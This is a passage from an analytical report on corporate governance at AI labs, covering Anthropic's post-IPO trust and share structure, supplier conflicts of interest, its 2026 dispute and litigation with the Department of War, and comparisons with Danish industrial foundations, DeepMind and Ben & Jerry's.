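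The founders may also choose to end their control ten years after the offering. Once Class F is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors the trust does not choose. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so nobody could replace most of the directors at a single annual meeting. Companies once used staggered boards like this to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which is plausible because the trust would have four seats and the other votes would be scattered among many investors.

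### Ways to block or end the trust

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the trust agreement, which critics had long asked to see, and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, gives the main rules, and loops describes one more from the charter in force before the offering.

| Step | Who must agree | What happens |
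| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking the appointment of one "designated" trust director | The board's nominating committee, then employees | The trust's candidate does not take the seat |
| Blocking that director's removal without cause | The board's nominating committee, then employees | The director stays |
| Ending the trust from outside | 85% of ordinary shareholders | The trust loses its power over the board |
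| Ending the trust from inside | The trust and Anthropic's board | The trust withdraws |
| Converting Class T into ordinary stock (charter before the offering) | The trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock | The trust's special voting rights end |

Before the offering, the Financial Times had also reported a threshold for the trust of 85% of stockholders' voting power. A threshold this high weakens AI Lab Watch's worry that a few large investors could get rid of the trust whenever they liked. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company, but they hold Class N stock, which normally has no vote.

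How hard it would be to reach 85% depends on which votes count. If the founders' 50.1% counted, other shareholders could never end the trust without them, and the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. If only Class A votes counted, any group with more than 15% of them could block a vote to end the trust. The founders' own shares, roughly a tenth of the whole company and a larger part of the Class A stock, would give them most of that 15%. 凤凰网 mentions the rule when describing what happens after the founders leave, when there would be no Class F votes to count.

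A Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June, before these documents were public, treated investors' ability to end the trust by supermajority, which Fortune called a "kill switch", as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper still rated Anthropic's model as the better one, though not as a resolution of the tension between mission and profit. One argument for a written rule is that everyone at least knows in advance how much agreement is needed to overrule the trust. OpenAI's investors and staff had no formal way to overrule the nonprofit's board in 2023, but they got their way anyway.

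If the trust ended, the company would still be a public benefit corporation (PBC). KSL reports that even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would have to follow the charter's public-purpose provisions. But that duty only requires them to balance the purpose against profit, and only shareholders can sue over that balance.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust together?

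Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The rule about the designated director shows how they could do it and how far their power goes.

If the trustees wanted to stop the release of a model they considered dangerous, and none of the seven directors agreed, the trustees could immediately replace three of the four directors they chose. If they tried to remove the fourth, the designated director, without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee could refuse and refer the matter to employees. If employees sided with the committee, the designated director would stay and vote for the release with the three directors elected by the founders. The trust would then lose the vote four to three, although it formally elects a majority of the board.

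Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can resist the trust. She is allowed to serve because Anthropic has an exemption as a "controlled company", a status it holds because the trust can elect most of the board. Trustees must also give the committee advance notice when they choose new trustees, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The founders and employees can block the trust's choice of director, but they cannot put their own candidate in the seat, and they have no power over the other three seats that the trust fills. The trust may also remove the designated director for cause. Such a dispute would endanger the trust only if the designated director, whom it presumably chose, had come to disagree with it.

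Blocking an appointment could still change the result of a board vote. If the designated seat stayed empty, the trust and the founders would each have elected three of the six remaining directors. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can still break ties, as he could before the offering, he would have the deciding vote. This scenario is plausible because the board had an empty seat in late October.

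Two precautions could protect the trustees, but neither would be easy to take after a dispute had begun. A board can normally change the membership of its committees, so directors chosen by the trust could appoint a more independent nominating committee while they still had a majority. The trustees could also choose a designated director who has employees' respect and is willing to defy managers.

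Mowshowitz is therefore right about a dispute over control of the board majority. The founders and employees can stop the trust from taking that control, but they cannot necessarily abolish the trust. Their power to block the trust may be new. Before the offering, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust and inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

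### Employees as judges

TechCrunch's report, as 凤凰网 summarises it, compares the employee vote with the revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI and suggests that Anthropic has written that kind of power into its rules. But OpenAI's staff won by threatening to leave, which could have destroyed the company, whereas Anthropic's staff could settle a dispute over the designated director by voting, without anyone resigning.

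Anthropic's employees know more about its models than most outsiders, and some joined because they worried about AI's dangers. A trustee who could not persuade them that a release was reckless might have a weak case. Employees could also cripple the company by leaving, so it may be wiser for trustees to consult them before a dispute becomes a crisis.

Employees paid partly in stock have a reason to favour growth, as the theory of amoral drift predicts. At Anthropic, they would settle a dispute between trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price and founders who each held Class A shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The committee can refer a dispute to employees when it disagrees with the trust, but the published summary does not describe a matching right for the trust to ask employees to overrule the founders.

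Employees vote with Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor. This keeps rivals' staff out of Anthropic's elections, but it may also exclude some of the best-informed critics, since safety researchers who leave in protest often join another AI company. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on particular protections in the company's structure, so employees may have some say over changes to those protections as well as over the designated director.

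### Investors who are also suppliers

On the day the offering closed, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. Zinner reports that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. After the sale, Google owned 13.4% of the company and Amazon, which did not take part, owned 14.6%. The underwriters' extra shares then slightly diluted both stakes.

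All the stock in the private sale was Class N. If Amazon or Google sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A stock and gain votes, but those votes are still part of the 49.9%. Amazon and Google's leverage as suppliers comes from their contracts.

Broadcom has the most varied relationship with Anthropic, as a supplier, potential lender and shareholder. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, or 13% if it issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". In November Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock.

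Google's terms create a more direct conflict with safety. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. If the directors delayed a model by three months for further testing, the lost sales could push revenue below a target. They would know that the delay could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in funding, even if Google made no threat and cast no vote. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how likely this is.

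The offering reduced that pressure, at least for now. Google paid about $10 billion in cash for its new shares, which halved the $20 billion it had still been offering conditionally. AMD paid $2.5 billion that would otherwise have depended on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales, well above the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year after September 2026. Zinner cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

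The longer-term commitments for computing power are much larger. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts them at $895.4 billion and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can pay them only if it grows very quickly or keeps raising money. Even a director who owns no shares and does not fear investors has to consider whether the company could pay its bills during a long pause.

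Anthropic is less dependent on a single supplier than OpenAI was in 2023, when OpenAI relied on Microsoft for both its servers and most of its capital. Anthropic buys computing power from several competing companies, so it can turn to another if one becomes difficult. But they all profit when Anthropic uses more computing power, and none would gain commercially from a pause.

### Protection from investors, or power for insiders

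In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights and companies that try to serve people besides shareholders, and has written about what could come next for Anthropic. They considered the company's status as a public benefit corporation, its trustees and its classes of stock, and asked what would make a commitment to safety precautions last when it conflicted sharply with profit.

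The share classes partly answer this question. They would prevent a fund that disliked an expensive safety delay from replacing the directors, and a buyer from taking control by acquiring enough stock, both of which are possible at an ordinary listed company. According to Popular AI, this could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. It also keeps a foreign government or an aggressive rival from buying a majority of the votes on the stock market.

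Investors have often accepted such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. The difference does not prove that founders' control improves performance, because the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on it. Shareholders' returns also do not measure how well a company protects anyone else.

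The founders' control helps safety only if they use it for that purpose. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but they hold a great deal of stock and, unlike the trustees, have a financial interest in the company. If they decided that competition required Anthropic to take a serious risk, shareholders who objected could not outvote them. Popular AI observes that buying Anthropic's shares or subscribing to Claude leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses largely to the same few people.

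A commitment can survive a conflict with profit only if someone who does not benefit from breaking it is willing to enforce it. In this structure, only the trustees are clearly in a position to do that. They can still choose most of the board, and the high threshold for ending the trust gives them some security. But the founders' influence over the designated seat makes it harder for the trustees to act against the founders, which is when their independence would matter most.

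Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received roughly a twentieth of the company as 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the offering price, they were worth about $70 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has both votes and money, whereas Anthropic's trust has only votes and the fund has only money. This separation spares the trustees the Foundation's conflict of interest, but the fund's wealth gives the people it is meant to help no power over how Anthropic builds AI.

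## On what authority did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic refused on the same authority any supplier has to turn down a contract. No voter or law had given it a mandate to decide how the US military uses AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not claim one. In February 2026 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. A judge in California ruled in August that this punishment was illegal. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld one part of it, which rested on a different law, but neither court decided who should control military AI.

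### The two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's commercial terms restricted. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

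Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a model that the department had installed.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that surveillance laws had not been written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. As Claude's manufacturer, Anthropic is well placed to judge its reliability, but the adequacy of the law is a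 political question on which the company has no special standing.

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

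The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had never applied that label to an American company, according to the March ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

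Other officials were still treating Anthropic as a partner. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the memo justifying the designation, wrote to Amodei in an email, "we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

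### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it had to challenge the two designations separately. Judge Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and issued her final ruling on 27 August.

| Government measure | Result by mid-November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin found it to be unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful; the department conceded it had no legal basis |
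| Designation under a law on military procurement, section 3252 | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic had asked for a rehearing |

Lin's central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

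She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond, and that the designation did not fit section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read the law as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department had first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that a future version might be poisoned. Lin saw no articulable reason to expect either. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing.

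The ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government but gives the company no say over military policy. In March Lin had written that the question of who should decide what is safe "is not for this Court to answer in this litigation". In August she repeated that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. Anthropic agreed that it would have been legal for the department to quietly replace Claude because it disliked the terms. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

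The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable and opaque models like Claude are. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had earlier called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to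 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two courts applied different laws, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile. Lin thought the security rationale was a pretext for retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had not broken any constitutional limit. Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but do not let it punish a contractor for using Claude elsewhere.

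On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the panel relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described a narrower kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

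### How much pressure Anthropic withstood

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is tiny beside Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The threatened punishment was far more serious. Anthropic estimated that, if imposed in full, it would eliminate between half and all of the company's revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

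Amodei knew about the threat when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put its principles ahead of money. The company lost much less than it had risked, because Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. The government cited Anthropic's growth that spring as proof that the label had done no harm, but Lin gave this little weight because her order had been protecting the company at the time.

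Refusing may also have helped Anthropic commercially. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, which suggests that its position was popular among people AI companies want to hire. Some of Anthropic's own staff had joined because of its safety commitments and might have left if it had given in. Ben Thompson, who had pressed the legitimacy objection in March, wrote in June in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's actions were understandable as business and that it was unusual in how it justified them.

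On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the old promise to pause development. So within three days the company gave up that promise because rivals would not match it, but kept its two restrictions even though rivals were ready to take the work. Dropping the restrictions would have meant helping directly with uses it thought dangerous, while keeping the promise could have made it fall behind the other leading labs. The refusal therefore does not show that Anthropic would accept falling behind for safety.

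An elected president and the officials he appoints have a claim to speak for the public, unlike investors who push a company to abandon its mission. The more Anthropic's structure protects it from outside pressure, the better it can also resist a government with a democratic mandate.

### Whether elected officials should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thompson's argument is more careful, because he wants Congress to set the limits by law. In June he added that it hardly matters whether today's models are powerful enough to justify drastic government action, since a later model will be.

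This is hard to dispute as a principle about military command, and Amodei accepted it. In his statement of 26 February he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The two sides disputed whether a restriction in a contract takes such a decision away from officials. A fixed rule does so only weakly, because commanders know about it in advance and can use another tool.

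The department had a stronger complaint about exceptions. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But if exceptions had worked as Michael described, an Anthropic executive could have decided by phone during a battle what the military was allowed to do. Such exceptions would have given the military more flexibility than a flat prohibition, but they would also have given Anthropic more control over operations.

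Hegseth also treats the executive branch as if it were the whole public. Voters chose Trump, but they also chose Congress, which makes the laws that bind him. The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to Congress, as Thompson wants, but it is a poor safeguard wherever the law does not yet address what the technology can do. Some members of Congress apparently did not see Anthropic's refusal as an attack on democracy. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would forbid the department from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

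### Whether refusing to sell is a kind of rule

Anthropic's simplest defence is that it offered a product on terms the department was free to reject, and gave no orders. Lawfare made the same point from the buyer's side: "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the day the government cut off Anthropic. Nothing in Lin's account suggests the refusal stopped a military operation.

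Software licences commonly restrict use, and the department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without treating them as a threat. Both facts weaken the possible objection that Anthropic was not refusing to sell Claude, but wanted to sell it and keep some control over its use.

In February Anthropic turned down a proposed contract, which is different from defying the state. When the government issued a legally binding export control order in June, the company obeyed. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Thompson quotes the company's announcement that, to comply, it had to switch both models off for every customer. Anthropic did so even though it argued publicly that the security flaw behind the order was minor.

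A supplier's right to refuse still has limits. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to obey, sue or break the law, and it could no longer have said that it was merely declining a sale. The right also seems unobjectionable mainly because the buyer can go elsewhere. If only one lab had a model that could decide a war, or if every leading lab insisted on the same terms, a refusal would largely determine what the country could do. The legitimacy objection is about that future, so this defence works well against the Pentagon's 2026 complaint but will weaken if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts. It also cannot show what entitles a company to build and hold such a model.

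### Protecting the public from its own government

Amodei argues, more ambitiously, that some limits protect democracy from the people in office. In a January 2026 essay, he called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government that can watch all its citizens can find and intimidate its opponents, which makes it harder to vote out. On this view, a limit on surveillance protects the public's power to remove its rulers, and serving an elected president does not give an official enough reason to dismiss it.

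Many people outside Anthropic took its side in court. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to file a supporting brief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from 149 former judges and from retired senior military officers. This support shows that Anthropic's concern was widely shared, but none of these groups could authorise the company to act for the public.

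The argument fits the restriction on surveillance much better than the one on autonomous weapons, which Anthropic defended mainly on grounds of reliability. It also fits awkwardly with the company's stated duty to humanity. The contract protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence, so people in other countries gained little from the restriction.

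A private contract is a fragile way to protect a right, and a lasting limit on surveillance would have to come from a law. Anthropic could not check whether the department kept to the terms or stop a competitor from accepting looser ones, and it could give up the terms itself in the next negotiation. The refusal probably did more good by making the department's demand public, so that voters and members of Congress could object to it. Lin's ruling protects this kind of publicity.

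### Who decided inside the two labs

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei negotiated for Anthropic, attended the meeting with Hegseth alongside head of policy Sarah Heck, and issued the refusal. The court's 59-page order does not mention Anthropic's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That omission does not rule out that they discussed the matter, since the case did not depend on how the company reached its decision. But the trust had no formal veto over a contract, and in February it had not yet appointed a majority of the board.

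This makes the refusal much better evidence about Amodei than about the structure around him. A determined chief executive of an ordinary corporation could have refused too, and courts would probably have treated it as a business decision. To credit the trust with the refusal, Anthropic would have to show that the trustees examined the two restrictions and could have changed the outcome. It could say whether it consulted them without revealing anything secret. If it did not, it made one of its most important decisions about public power without consulting the body it presents as the public's safeguard.

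OpenAI made the opposite choice, and outsiders know even less about how it decided. In a 27 February memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing as an angry competitor, and the obvious body to give an independent judgement was the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract or had any input into it.

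The answer would help show how much the Foundation's control matters. If the company's directors treated the contract as ordinary business instead of a safety and security issue, they could take the revenue into account, and the committee might have had no say. In that case, the nonprofit's strongest remaining power would not cover selling AI for military use, the use that most worries people who make the legitimacy objection.

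## Have similar structures lasted in other companies?

Some similar structures have lasted more than a century, though mostly in companies that could pay for their own growth. In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control many of the largest businesses. Two well-known attempts elsewhere failed. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, spent years seeking an independent legal structure and never got one. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board with contractual rights over its social mission, but by early 2026 none of its independent directors remained.

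### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. It has no owners or members, and *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) stresses that a founder who gives a company to one cannot take it back. The brewer Carlsberg has had such a foundation since 1876, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy* (Thomsen, 2013) estimated that foundation-owned companies made up 5 to 10% of the Danish economy but accounted for most of the stock market's value and most business research spending.

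The foundations behind Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk each own less than a third of the shares but cast about three-quarters of the votes, because their shares carry more votes than publicly traded ones. In the autumn of 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace the company's chairman and other independent directors because it thought they had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for obesity drugs. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the foundation got its way, but it was trying to improve the company's commercial performance, which staff and investors also wanted.

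The best statistical evidence comes from *Industrial foundations as long‐term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which followed 394 foundation-owned Danish firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies.

| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Closed or taken over | 1.5% | 2.8% |
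| Assets financed by owners' capital instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The foundation-owned firms averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers also compared only large firms. Most of the differences remained, but the difference in closures and takeovers between foundation-owned and family-owned firms was no longer statistically significant. A committed family may therefore keep a company independent about as well as a foundation does, at least over ten years.

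Selection bias is a bigger problem. Founders usually donate a company once it is mature, often some 30 years after starting it, so firms that failed young could never become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore compared firms that had reached the age of 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary firms had disappeared by age 60, against 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison is more convincing, but it does not remove the bias, since a company donated at age 45 must already have survived to 45. Founders who care about the long term may also be more likely to choose a foundation, in which case the comparison credits the foundation with the effect of habits the company already had.

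The evidence on profits is favourable but thinner. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, calls the model financially sustainable but warns that it depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Much of this research comes from one group at Copenhagen Business School. In a 2019 *Corrigendum*, Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project behind the 2018 study. The results rest on company accounts, so the funding is no reason to reject them, but replication by researchers without such funding would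 be valuable.

Thomsen and colleagues define industrial foundations as nonprofits whose most important goal is to preserve a company. By that definition, a foundation that keeps Carlsberg brewing for another century has succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic claim that their structures would make them give up revenue, or even fall behind, if safety required it. Even if the results are right, a study of company survival cannot test that claim, because a lab could survive by abandoning its mission.

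### Public supervision in Denmark

An industrial foundation has no owners who could dismiss its board, so Danish law gives part of that job to the state. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, keeps a register of these foundations and supervises them. A foundation's board needs official consent to change its charter or take extraordinary steps that could endanger the charter's purpose. The agency can also remove board members who are unfit or seriously neglect their duties.

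The agency checks that the people who control Novo Nordisk obey the founder's charter, which may serve the public well or badly. It does not tell the company which drugs to sell. California's attorney general has a similar role at OpenAI, but he gets notice of certain changes and must go to court to stop them, whereas a Danish board cannot change its charter until the authorities agree. No agency of this kind supervises Anthropic's trustees.

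### DeepMind's search for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a small London company, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders, led by Demis Hassabis, worried about one corporation controlling very powerful AI. They got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes, and secured an agreement that reportedly put any artificial general intelligence they built under the legal control of an ethics board. Google never disclosed who sat on that board, so outsiders could not check whether it did anything.

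DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, including forms that nonprofits use. They had little bargaining power because Google owned all of DeepMind, supplied its computers and covered its losses. In 2019 Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. In April 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, under Hassabis.

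The promise about military use lasted only slightly longer than the talks. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts the resignation of Alex Turner, a researcher who said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The post calls this a "cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold the company on the condition that Google would not allow such use.

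DeepMind arguably kept much of its scientific freedom for years because Google valued Hassabis and did not want to lose him. His influence was real, but it came from his personal standing with Google's executives, which a successor could not inherit, rather than from any office. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that by August 2026 Google DeepMind was having to compete without him. DeepMind had no independent board to protect that freedom in his place.

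### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's got in writing much of what DeepMind had wanted. When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought it in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the brand's social mission and integrity. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief written for the side suing Unilever, sets out the main powers:

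- The board could stop the chief executive from launching products, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.
- Independent directors held a majority and chose their own successors.
- Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.

The brief quotes Unilever's lawyer at the time: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The arrangement seems to have worked for two decades. By the plaintiffs' account, the board stopped a factory in Vermont from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. Those decisions cost Unilever money, but they also helped sell the brand to customers who liked its principles.

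The conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever got around the decision in 2022 by selling the brand's rights there to another business, and Ben & Jerry's board sued. They settled that December, with Unilever promising to respect the board's authority and pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking two of the donations (Fortune, 2024) and of censoring statements about Gaza.

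In March 2025 Unilever began the process that led to the departure of Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, and in April it started an audit of the brand's charitable foundation, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The plaintiffs call both actions retaliation. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

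In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, including years already served. The limit forced out Mittal and two others. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the other two had ties to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

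Magnum's case has some merit. Directors who choose their own successors and never have to leave can become unaccountable, and term limits are a common remedy. Magnum also accuses Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. But if Magnum had wanted only better governance, it could have applied the term limit only to future service or asked the independent directors to adopt it.

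On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims brought by Ben & Jerry's independent directors, and part of an eighth. Stempel, in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reports that Castel reasoned the merger agreement did not let the directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments. Castel has not decided whether Unilever or Magnum broke the agreement in other ways, so the directors' main complaint may fail without any court examining it.

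Five days after the ruling, the company announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes the directors' backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. They may be committed activists, but they now know what happened to their predecessors. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that co-founder Ben Cohen argued the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

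### Why some lasted

The Danish foundations can outvote all other shareholders, so they don't need a court to make an owner keep a promise. The Ben & Jerry's board had rights against an owner that controlled the budget, the chief executive's job and, in practice, the company's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic address some of this weakness by giving the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust special stock that lets them appoint or elect directors, which is much harder to ignore than a contractual right to be consulted. These powers are also better protected than xAI's public-benefit status, which the company could drop without asking any outside body.

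| | Danish foundations | Ben & Jerry's board | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
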